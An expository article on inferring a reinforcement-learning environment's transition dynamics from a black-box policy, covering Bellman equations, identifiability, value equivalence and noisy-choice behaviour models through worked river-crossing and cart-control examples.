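# Inferring an environment's transition dynamics from a black-box policy

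## What is given, what is sought, and what a policy can show

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act in an environment. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The environment's *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. Engineers usually have the environment and want the policy. Inferring transition dynamics from a policy reverses this task. An investigator has the finished policy but not the environment, and tries to work out from the agent's behaviour how the environment responds to its actions.

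The investigator is typically an outsider with *black-box access*, meaning she can choose the policy's inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its parameters or inner workings. She may still be able to learn a lot. For example, a navigation robot's policy can reveal the floor plan of a private building. A very capable agent may have learned regularities in its environment that nobody has managed to model, and anyone checking its plans for safety would want those regularities in a usable form.

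### The Markov decision process

The standard model of acting over time is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

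Suppose an agent at the start of a trip can cross a river by an unreliable bridge or a safe detour. The bridge holds with probability $p$ and takes the agent to its goal in one step. Otherwise, the agent falls into the river, and the trip ends in either case. The detour never fails but takes three steps, from the start to a first bend, then to a second bend, then to the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The discount factor $\gamma$ and the true value of $p$ are both 0.9.

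To compare the two routes one needs *value functions*. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy, a star replaces the $\pi$, and the two functions satisfy Bellman's equations, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents as the basis of value-based methods:

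$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

An *optimal policy* picks, in every state, an action with the highest $Q^*$. At the start of the river crossing, the bridge has a $Q^*$ of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The detour gives a reward of 1 for certain, but two steps later, so its $Q^*$ is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The optimal agent therefore takes the bridge.

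These formulas show why it is hard to recover the dynamics from a policy. The dynamics enter $Q^*$ through a sum, which reduces a distribution over next states to one number. The policy then shows only which action has the largest number. Someone who sees the agent step onto the bridge learns that one quantity exceeded another, but does not see the numbers 0.9 and 0.81.

### Three directions of inference

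Dynamics, reward and policy hang together, so that in principle one can fix two of them and ask about the third.

| Task | Known | Sought | At the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Dynamics, reward | Policy | The bridge holds 90% of the time and only arrival pays, so the agent should take it |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Dynamics, policy | Reward | The agent takes a bridge that holds 90% of the time, so a fall costs it at most 0.9 |
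| Inferring the dynamics | Reward, policy | Dynamics | The agent takes the bridge and only arrival pays, so the bridge holds at least 81% of the time |

Value iteration, a textbook planning algorithm that Murphy describes, starts with every value at zero and applies the right-hand side of Bellman's equation to all states in repeated sweeps. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. In the river example, all the values are correct after two sweeps.

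*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. IRL takes the dynamics as known. Suppose a fall gives the agent a reward of $-c$, where $c$ is unknown. The bridge is then worth $0.9 - 0.1c$, and if the agent prefers it to an alternative worth 0.81, $c$ is at most 0.9. If instead the reward is known but the probability $p$ of crossing safely is not, the same preference implies $p \geq 0.81$. Both calculations only bound the unknown quantity, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

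Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) treated the recovery of dynamics as a privacy problem in *How You Act Tells a Lot*. Their attacker knows the states, actions, reward and discount factor, and wants to recover the environment in which a policy was trained. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) approached the recovery of dynamics through the debate over whether capable agents need a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, they described it as the inference problem that planning and IRL do not address.

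Knowing the reward is a substantial assumption. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, points out that behaviour alone cannot determine both the goal and the model, even in principle, without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. In the river example, the crossing can be explained by a bridge that holds 95% of the time and a penalty of 2 for falling, or by a bridge that holds 82% of the time and no penalty.

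### Which environment?

"The dynamics" can mean those of the environment in which the agent learned its policy, those of the environment in which it now acts, or the agent's *subjective dynamics*, the ones it acts as if it believed. All three are the same in a tidy experiment, but they can differ.

Suppose that the bridge held 90% of the time during training, but that training was short. The agent tried the bridge four times, fell in twice, and learned a policy suited to a bridge that holds half the time. The bridge has since rotted and now holds 60% of the time. The agent, no longer learning, takes the detour. From this, an investigator concludes that $p \leq 0.81$. Her conclusion is true of the subjective dynamics (0.5), false of the training environment (0.9), and true of the bridge today (0.6) only by accident. If someone had repaired the bridge so that it held 95% of the time, the agent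 would still take the detour and she would still conclude that $p \leq 0.81$.

A policy can reflect the environment it was trained in rather than the one it now acts in. Pan and colleagues trained an agent to walk through a grid with obstacles, then removed the obstacles, and found that it kept to its old route. They attributed this to the agent having memorised the training map. Such memorisation helps an attacker who wants to recover the training map, but anyone using the route to infer the present map would include obstacles that are no longer there.

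Subjective dynamics matter most where the agent is a person. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) observe that people often act sensibly on a wrong understanding of the physics, for instance by underestimating inertia. They fitted dynamics to the actions of 12 participants playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The fitted dynamics explained those actions better than the game's real dynamics did. An analyst who assumed that the players understood the controls would have had to attribute the real dynamics' poorer fit to clumsiness or odd goals.

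The investigator's assumption about where the agent performs well mostly determines which of the three she recovers, because the data and the arithmetic can be identical. Richens and colleagues make this explicit. Their main result assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible in the real environment, and their procedure then returns the real dynamics within an error bound. If one assumes instead that the agent acts almost optimally relative to its own model, the same procedure returns the subjective dynamics. It is therefore unclear what a reported value for $p$ refers to unless the investigator also states in which environment she assumed the agent was competent.

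Being able to assign "subjective" beliefs to a policy does not show that the policy relies on a model. Richens and colleagues note that even a policy that chooses completely at random may be assigned beliefs and a utility function. Where their theorem does yield a model, *Math for AI safety* adds that the theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents that model.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

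**Single actions.** The minimum data is one state and the action the policy gives there. If that action is "bridge", $p$ is at least 0.81, and if it is "detour", $p$ is at most 0.81. Repeating the query adds nothing if the policy is deterministic. Querying other states may help, including states the agent would never reach on its own, but it is unsafe to assume that a trained policy is near-optimal in states it rarely encountered during training.

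**Action probabilities.** Many policies are noisy, and the noise carries information about how close a decision was. A common model says that the agent favours better actions exponentially:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Reddy and colleagues model their players with a rule of this form. With $\beta = 10$ and the gap of 0.09 between bridge and detour, the agent takes the bridge about 71% of the time. An investigator who knows $\beta$ can work backwards from that probability to $p = 0.90$, whereas a single action gave her only a bound on $p$. If the black box returns only sampled actions, she can still estimate $p$ from 100 repeated queries with a standard error of about 0.02.

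However, this precision depends heavily on $\beta$. If the agent's true $\beta$ is 5, the same 71% implies that the bridge holds 99% of the time; if $\beta$ is 20, it implies that the bridge holds about 86% of the time.

**Trajectories that show next states.** A trajectory records what the agent did and what happened next. Leaving out the rewards, its probability is a product, in a form that Murphy gives:

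$$P(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the initial state. The dynamics stand in this product as factors of their own, so every recorded step is a direct sample of $T$. Someone who watches 100 crossings and counts 90 arrivals can estimate $p$ at 0.90, with a standard error of 0.03. She needs no reward, no inverse temperature, and no assumption that the agent is any good.

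A policy alone contains no samples from the transition dynamics $T$. It supplies only the action distribution $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, so inferring anything about $T$ from it requires an assumption about why the agent acts as it does. Reddy and colleagues likewise note that ordinary methods for learning dynamics use triples of state, action and next state, while state-action pairs encode only indirectly which transitions the person expected, and those transitions may never have happened. An investigator who has next states should therefore use them first, since they remove much of the difficulty of the black-box problem.

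Trajectories sample only the environment in which the agent acts now, so crossings of the rotten bridge would reveal the current 0.6 but not the 0.9 of training. They also cover only the actions that the agent takes. An agent that always walks the detour never provides a sample of the bridge, but its refusal to cross still bounds $p$ if we assume that it chooses well.

**Answers under many goals.** A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as an input along with the state, so an investigator can test how it would act under different goals. Suppose she raises the reward for arriving by the detour from 1 to $x$, which makes the detour worth $0.81x$. If the agent still takes the bridge at $x = 1.10$ but switches to the detour at $x = 1.12$, then $p$ lies between 0.891 and 0.907. She learns this from deterministic actions alone, without observing a crossing. She can narrow the range as far as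 she likes with further queries, and the method works just as well on a route that the agent ordinarily avoids.

Whether varying the goals works better than collecting trajectories depends on what the trajectories cover. If they include many crossings, counting those is simpler and assumes less. Varied goals can reveal transitions that the trajectories miss, but only if the agent is competent under each goal the investigator poses. The choice of goals also matters. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct goals whose best achievable chance of success depends on only one transition probability, so good performance on them certifies the agent's model of that transition but not of the rest of the environment.

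An agent's $Q$-values would be more informative than its choices, but a policy doesn't output them, so they are unavailable with black-box access. Even $Q$-values can leave the dynamics ambiguous. According to *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025), exact values reveal the next state if the dynamics are deterministic and no two states share a value. In the river example, the start and the first bend both have a value of 0.9. The detour's $Q^*$ is 0.81 and its first step gives no reward, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it must lead to a state with value $0.81/0.9 = 0.9$. That state could be the first bend, but the values fit equally well with a "detour" that leaves the agent at the start. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in mazes with cells at equal distance from the goal, and proves that $Q$-values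 under enough suitable goals remove it.

When we observe optimal actions instead of $Q$-values, adding more goals does not always determine the transition dynamics. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that two environments with different transition probabilities can have the same optimal actions for every reward that depends only on the state and action. Rewards that also depend on the next state usually determine the dynamics, at least in states where the agent has a choice.

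## Why many environments explain the same policy

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a *well-posed* problem. A solution must exist, there must be only one, and it must change only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that fails any of these is *ill-posed*. Problems that involve reasoning backwards from effects to causes are often ill-posed. For example, it is hard to infer from the present temperatures along a metal bar how the heat was spread an hour ago, because very different initial distributions would by now have cooled to almost the same state.

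Pan and colleagues call recovering transition dynamics from a policy "fundamentally ill-posed" because different dynamics can explain the same policy. Uniqueness is therefore the condition for well-posedness that fails most plainly. The *identified set* contains all transition dynamics compatible with the observed policy and the stated assumptions. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value for every member of that set. The dynamics as a whole are identifiable only if the set has a single member, which is almost never the case when the only evidence is one policy.

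### One choice at the river

Suppose that a failed crossing no longer ends the agent's trip. With probability $p$ the bridge takes the agent to the goal in one step, and otherwise the agent ends up back at the fork, having lost that step. The detour surely takes $m$ steps. The reward and the discount factor stay the same, but each step on the way to the goal now costs one factor of 0.9, including the first. (The earlier calculation left the first step undiscounted. That divides the value of both routes by 0.9 and changes no comparison.)

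The detour is worth $0.9^m$. An agent that keeps trying the bridge gets a value $V$ that satisfies

$$V = 0.9\,\big[p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\,V\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{0.9p}{0.1 + 0.9p}$$

Setting this equal to $0.9^m$ and solving for $p$ gives the point at which an optimal agent switches.

| Steps in the detour ($m$) | Value of the detour | The agent prefers the bridge if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
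| 2 | 0.810 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.212 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.160 |

As a rough check, crossing the bridge takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so an agent that hardly discounted would switch near $p = 1/m$. The thresholds in the table are a little lower because discounting favours a risky option that might succeed immediately.

An investigator who sees the agent take the bridge at $m = 4$ learns only that $p$ is at least 0.212. A bridge that fails three times out of four produces the same policy as one that never fails. If the agent had taken the detour, she would have learned that $p$ is at most 0.212, which is much more informative. How much she learns depends on which route the agent takes, and she can't know that in advance.

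Even this bound depends on where a failed crossing leads. With a three-step detour, taking the bridge implies $p \geq 0.81$ if a failure ends the trip and $p \geq 0.299$ if it returns the agent to the fork one step later. If failures are split evenly between the two, the bound is about 0.70. An investigator who doesn't know how the failures divide can conclude only that $p \geq 0.299$.

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give an even smaller example in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*. In one state, an expert takes action $a_1$, which can lead to the goal, and never tries $a_2$. Her choice implies that $a_1$ is more likely than $a_2$ to reach the goal. If each probability could be anything from 0 to 1, this rules out half of the possible pairs. Their full method combines many such comparisons with recorded transitions, but they say the constraints still leave infinitely many solutions.

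Hadamard's other two conditions can also fail at the river. Existence fails when the observations contradict each other. If an agent takes the bridge when the detour has two steps but avoids it when the detour has five, $p$ would have to be both above 0.474 and below 0.160. This is impossible, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps the agent isn't optimal, or the bridge changed between the two observations.

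Stability fails because an optimal policy can change abruptly when the dynamics change slightly. At $m = 4$, the agent takes the detour if $p$ is 0.21 and the bridge if $p$ is 0.22. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an optimal agent's choice typically doesn't vary smoothly with the reward, the discount factor or the dynamics. A slight flaw in training can therefore switch the agent's route, which changes the investigator's conclusion from "$p$ is at least 0.212" to "$p$ is at most 0.212".

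Even learning values, which are more informative than choices, wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose she learned the value of the bridge to within 0.01. She could place $p$ between 0.19 and 0.21 if the true $p$ is 0.2, but only between 0.82 and 1 if it is 0.9. A reliable bridge seldom fails and each failure wastes only one step, so the bridge's value hardly depends on exactly how reliable it is.

### Counting the unknowns

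The river has one unknown probability, but an environment given as a full table has far more. For each state and action, the table lists the probability of every next state. These probabilities sum to 1, so the last one is fixed by the others. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the table therefore has $(|S|-1)\,|S|\,|A|$ free numbers. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives the same count. For 10 states and 4 actions, it is $9 \times 10 \times 4 = 360$.

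A deterministic policy picks one of 4 actions in each of 10 states, so there are $4^{10}$ such policies, or about a million. Observing one of them narrows the environment to one of about a million regions in a 360-dimensional space. If the policy is optimal, each chosen action is at least as good as its three alternatives, which gives 30 inequalities. These inequalities shrink the set of possible environments but don't usually lower its dimension. If the chosen actions are strictly better than the others, the policy stays optimal under any small change to the 360 numbers that keeps them valid probabilities.

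A stochastic policy is more informative because its action probabilities are exact quantities, with three free numbers in each state and at most 30 in total. Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity of rewards with this kind of count. A reward that depends on the state and action has $10 \times 4 = 40$ entries, and subtracting the 30 from the policy leaves 10 free. The same subtraction for the dynamics leaves 330 free.

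Counts like these can mislead when some of the equations repeat each other. For rewards, though, Cao and colleagues also prove an exact result. Their agent receives a bonus for keeping its actions random, with weight $1/\beta$, and its best policy is then an exponential rule of the kind introduced earlier, with inverse temperature $\beta$. They show that for any observed policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and for any list of state values $v$ whatsoever, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal with those values:

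$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The 10 free numbers are the values of the 10 states. We can infer from the policy how the actions compare within each state, but not how the states compare in value.

One can turn the equation round to treat the dynamics as the unknown:

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[v(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) - R(s,a)\right]$$

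For a fixed list of values $v$, not all equal, the equation places one linear condition on each of the 40 distributions in $T$. This reduces the free numbers in each distribution from 9 to 8, leaving 320 in total. The investigator doesn't know the 10 values either, so adding them brings the total to 330. Not every $v$ is possible, because the left side of the equation is an average of the entries of $v$, so the right side must lie between the smallest and largest entries. This limits the range of $v$ but doesn't, in general, reduce its number of dimensions.

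A policy contains information about the dynamics only because the agent cares what happens next. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0 and the reward depends only on the current state and action, the agent has no reason to care where its actions lead, so its policy contains no information about the dynamics.

Matching 360 unknowns would take at least 12 such policies for the same environment, each observed under a different goal, even if none of their information overlapped. The other option is to start with fewer unknowns, which Pan and colleagues did by assuming either explicit rules that the environment must obey or a list of candidate environments that contains the true one.

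### A continuous example

The ambiguity doesn't depend on large tables. Imagine a controller that keeps a cart near a target. The cart's distance from the target is $x$, the controller pushes with force $u$, and the next distance is

$$x' = ax + bu$$

Here $a$ determines what the cart does if left alone, and $b$ determines how strongly it responds to a push. The controller minimises the undiscounted sum of $x^2 + u^2$ over all future steps, which penalises both being off target and pushing. The best rule is $u = -Kx$, where the constant $K$ is called the gain.

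Here an investigator can query the black box at as many distances as she likes, and each answer (other than at $x = 0$) tells her the same number $K$. She has one number and wants two. To see which pairs $(a,b)$ remain, write the lowest achievable cost from $x$ as $Px^2$. The standard solution is

$$P = 1 + \frac{a^2P}{1+b^2P}, \qquad K = \frac{abP}{1+b^2P}$$

and eliminating $P$ gives

$$K a^2 + (1-K^2)\,ab = K(1+b^2)$$

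For $a = b = 1$, the gain is $K = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. Because $1 - K^2 = K$, the condition simplifies to $a^2 + ab = 1 + b^2$. Every positive pair $(a, b)$ on this curve has the same optimal controller.

| $a$ | $b$ | Optimal gain | Without control, each step multiplies $x$ by | With control, each step multiplies $x$ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.896 | 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.896 | 0.587 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1 | 0.382 |
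| 1.4495 | 2 | 0.618 | 1.4495 | 0.213 |

When someone switches the controller off, the first cart drifts back towards the target, the second stays where it is, and the third moves 45% further away at every step. Nobody could tell from the policy whether switching the controller off is safe.

Without noise, observing the cart for one step would give $a - bK$, the factor in the last column, and that value and the optimality condition together determine a single pair $(a,b)$. Neither is enough by itself. A trajectory recorded under this controller shows only $a - bK$, however long it runs, because the controller always pushes in proportion to $x$.

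Noise adds more constants to find. Cao and colleagues study a noisy one-dimensional system of this type in which the size of the random disturbance may depend on both the state and the action. Its dynamics have six constants. The optimal policy is a bell curve whose centre is a linear function of the state, and three constants (a slope, an offset and a spread) describe it completely. They assume that the dynamics are known and ask about the reward, but someone trying to infer the dynamics would have to determine six unknown constants from only three known ones.

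### The same ambiguity in rewards

The linear example goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching the controller that minimises it. Lecture slides from McGill University credit him with solving the case of one-dimensional input, and Ng and Russell with extending the question to Markov decision processes in 2000. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identifies the size of this set, or "degeneracy", as a key issue. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that any policy in a fixed environment may have infinitely many such rewards.

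A reward of zero everywhere trivially makes every policy optimal, because no action is then better than any other. Similarly, if the reward depends only on the state, dynamics in which actions have no effect make every policy optimal. In the river example, a current would carry the agent to the goal whichever way it steps. If the reward also depends on the action, these dynamics explain only policies that always take the action with the highest immediate reward.

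Action probabilities rule out both trivial solutions. An agent that follows the exponential rule would choose evenly among its actions if they made no difference, so one that takes the bridge 71% of the time must value the routes differently. With a deterministic policy, the investigator has to exclude the trivial solutions another way, such as by assuming that the chosen action is better than the others by some minimum amount.

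Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that sets the observed policy furthest apart from other policies. This is a sensible way to get a usable answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is correct. An analogous rule for the dynamics at the river would return $p = 1$ for any agent that crosses, including one whose bridge fails two times out of three, because the bridge's advantage over a four-step detour is greatest when the bridge never fails.

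Some ambiguity in the reward is harder to spot. Suppose we add 9 to the reward whenever the agent arrives at the first bend of the detour and subtract 10 whenever it leaves. The subtraction comes one step later, so its discounted value on arrival is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the two changes cancel. Changes of this kind are called potential shaping. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave various kinds of data the same.

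For rewards, a second environment often resolves most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or sufficiently different dynamics, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, this involves 40 equations in 20 unknown state values. They add that the result is stable only if the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the solution. This stability requirement is Hadamard's third condition. For the dynamics, a second policy would remove at most another 30 of the remaining 330 unknowns.

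*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates two difficulties in inferring a reward. First, several rewards fit the same policy. Second, the investigator needs a model of how the reward leads to behaviour, and no simple model captures how people behave. Both difficulties also arise in inferring the dynamics. The identified set at the river is the interval from 0.212 to 1 only if the agent is optimal, and a different model of its behaviour gives a different set.

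**Why rewards are easier to search.** The set of compatible rewards is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. To see why, take a reward that depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for a policy $\pi$ to be optimal, which is that for every state $s$ and action $a$

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

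With the dynamics and the policy fixed, $V^\pi$ is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights reflect how often and how soon the agent visits each state. The inequalities are therefore linear in the reward, so if two rewards satisfy them, their average does too. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto thus describe the search for a compatible reward as a convex feasibility problem, a type for which good general methods exist, though these methods still have to avoid the zero reward.

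The dynamics enter the inequalities twice, once as $T$ and once inside $V^\pi$. In matrix form, $V^\pi = (I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $T_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. The constraints that Benac and colleagues derive contain this inverse multiplied by $T$. The inverse equals $I + \gamma T_\pi + \gamma^2 T_\pi^2 + \dots$, so the constraints multiply the unknown probabilities together along every path the agent might take.

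The set of environments that explain a policy need not be convex. Suppose a bridge has two spans that hold with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each span takes one step to cross, and a fall ends the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bridge is worth $0.81\,p_1p_2$. An agent instead takes a ten-step detour worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. This choice could be explained by a first span that always holds and a second that holds 40% of the time, which makes the bridge worth 0.324. Swapping the two probabilities explains the choice equally well. But in the average of these two environments, each span holds 70% of the time and the bridge is worth $0.81 \times 0.49 \approx 0.397$, so the agent would have crossed it.

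An investigator with two good explanations can't combine them by averaging, and a search that improves its guess step by step may settle on one without ever finding the other.

### Models that planning cannot tell apart

One might hope to do better by looking at the agent's planning instead of its choices. Grimm and colleagues asked when two models of an environment would lead a planner through exactly the same calculations. The basic calculation is the Bellman update, which takes any function $v$ on the states and returns the expected reward of one step under a policy $\pi$ plus the discounted value of where that step leads:

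$$(B_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" defines two models as *value equivalent*, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if the Bellman update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions cannot distinguish the models.

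The four-step detour provides an example. The first bend after the fork is three steps from the goal and has value 0.729, and the second bend is two steps away and has value 0.81. In the true environment, a step from the first bend always leads to the second. In another environment, that step takes the agent straight to the goal 29.9% of the time and otherwise leaves it at the first bend. The average value of the next state is $0.299 \times 1 + 0.701 \times 0.729 = 0.81$, as before. Every state keeps its value and every action keeps its $Q^*$, so the agent behaves identically even though the detour now takes a random number of steps.

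The two models are equivalent only with respect to this value function. With a discount factor of 0.5, the bends would be worth 0.125 and 0.25, and the gamble would lead on average to a value of about 0.39 instead of 0.25. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of both only the true model remains. If the reward is known, the dimension of the set is at most

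$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - n_\pi n_v\big)$$

where $n_\pi$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of independent policies and independent functions.

In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, four policies are enough to try every action in every state. The expected value of a constant function is known in advance, since probabilities sum to 1 in any model. With the constant function alone, the bound is $10 \times (40 - 4) = 360$, the full number of unknowns. Adding the optimal value function lowers it to 320, and each further independent function lowers it by another 40 until it reaches 0.

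An investigator who had every exact $Q^*$ value would still face 320 free numbers, compared with 330 for one who had a noisy agent's exact action probabilities and 360 for one who saw only deterministic actions. With only one task, knowing values instead of choices therefore helps very little. Adding tasks helps an investigator who has values but, as Batra's result showed, doesn't always help one who has only choices.

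Agents can also be built to ignore the differences. Grimm and colleagues recommend training models for value equivalence so that an agent with limited capacity can leave out whatever doesn't affect its planning. They argue that this principle explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the idea further and describes such models as able to disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. An agent like this may act perfectly even though its model has many of the transition probabilities wrong, so someone who could open the black box and read the model still might not find the true dynamics.

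How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proposes judging a data source's ambiguity by whether it causes problems for a given application, and the same test works for dynamics. An investigator who has seen an optimal agent take the bridge over a four-step detour knows that $p$ is at least 0.212. She can predict that the agent would also take the bridge over a five-step detour, where the threshold is 0.160, but not what it would do if the detour had three steps. She also has almost no idea how often the bridge fails.

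## Turning observed choices into constraints on the dynamics

To turn an agent's choices into constraints on the dynamics, an investigator needs a *behaviour model*, a rule that links the values of the available actions to the action the agent takes. She might assume that the agent always takes the best action, that it always takes an action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, or that it errs at random but makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

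Each model turns the choice of action $a$ in state $s$ into a different condition on $T$. In the table, $Q_T$ stands for the action values under dynamics $T$, and a star means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The last column applies each condition to the river crossing with a four-step detour, where a failed crossing returns the agent to the fork.

| Behaviour model | Condition on $T$ | At the river |
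|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | $Q^*_T(s,a) \geq Q^*_T(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | If the agent takes the bridge, $p \geq 0.212$ |
| Near-optimality | $Q^*_T(s,a) \geq \max_{a'} Q^*_T(s,a') - \varepsilon$ | If it takes the bridge and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $p \geq 0.050$ |
| Noisy choice | $\log \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q_T(s,a) - Q_T(s,a')\big]$ | If it takes the bridge 83.5% of the time and $\beta = 10$, $p = 0.5$ |

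A small margin weakens the bound a lot because trying the bridge once lowers the agent's return only slightly. If the bridge fails, the agent is back at the fork one step later and can still take the detour. Even if the bridge always fails, trying it once lowers the return by only 0.066, so with $\varepsilon = 0.07$ the agent's choice of the bridge would rule out nothing.

The noisy model gives an exact value instead of a bound, and it can also account for contradictory behaviour. An agent that takes the bridge on Monday and the detour on Tuesday is optimal only if the two routes are exactly equal in value, whereas under the noisy model every sequence of actions has nonzero probability. However, the investigator now has to know $\beta$ and decide what the noise is.

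### Where the noise comes from

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that arrived at the same exponential formula from different stories. In economics, the agent always optimises but knows things that the observer doesn't. Perhaps it carries a heavy load on some days and then prefers the sure route, so its choices look random only from outside. In machine learning, the agent receives a bonus for randomness, as in the model that Cao and colleagues use. Both stories lead to the "soft" Bellman equations, where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward of the step:

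$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The second equation replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth version that is slightly larger. As $\beta$ grows, the smooth version approaches the maximum and the agent's behavior approaches optimal. The agent comes closer to choosing all actions with equal probability as $\beta$ approaches 0.

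A third interpretation treats the noise as error. Rawat and Rust note that an early Bayesian approach to IRL used the exponential formula with the ordinary $Q^*$, so the agent makes mistakes but doesn't expect to make any later.

These accounts give different estimates of $p$ even when the investigator has the right $\beta$. Let $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$. If the agent picks a route once and commits to it, the bridge is worth 0.818 and the detour 0.656, and the agent takes the bridge with probability 0.835. If it chooses again after every failed crossing and follows the soft equations, the probability of taking the bridge is 0.852. An investigator who observed 0.835 and wrongly applied the soft equations would conclude that $p = 0.445$.

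### The maximum-causal-entropy likelihood

The version with a bonus for randomness is the *maximum causal entropy* (MCE) model. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random quantity is, and causal entropy adds up the unpredictability of the agent's actions, each judged from the state in which the agent takes it:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the word "causal" matters because the entropy of whole trajectories also includes the environment's randomness. An agent that maximised that entropy would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. At the river, with $\beta = 10$, the agent would get a bonus of about 0.06 each time it tried a bridge that holds half the time, purely because the outcome is uncertain. This would be a particular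 problem when inferring $p$, since the bonus depends on $p$.

To fit dynamics under the MCE model, the investigator looks for the $T$ that makes her records most probable. If they include next states, the log-likelihood is

$$\log L(T) = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \big[\log \pi_T(a \mid s) + \log T(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the exponential policy computed from the soft $Q$-values under $T$. The first term scores the agent's choices and the second scores what the environment did. Benac and colleagues use this likelihood, in a method from Herman and colleagues (2016), as a baseline. The method alternates between solving the soft Bellman equations for the current guess of $T$ and moving $T$ a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood.

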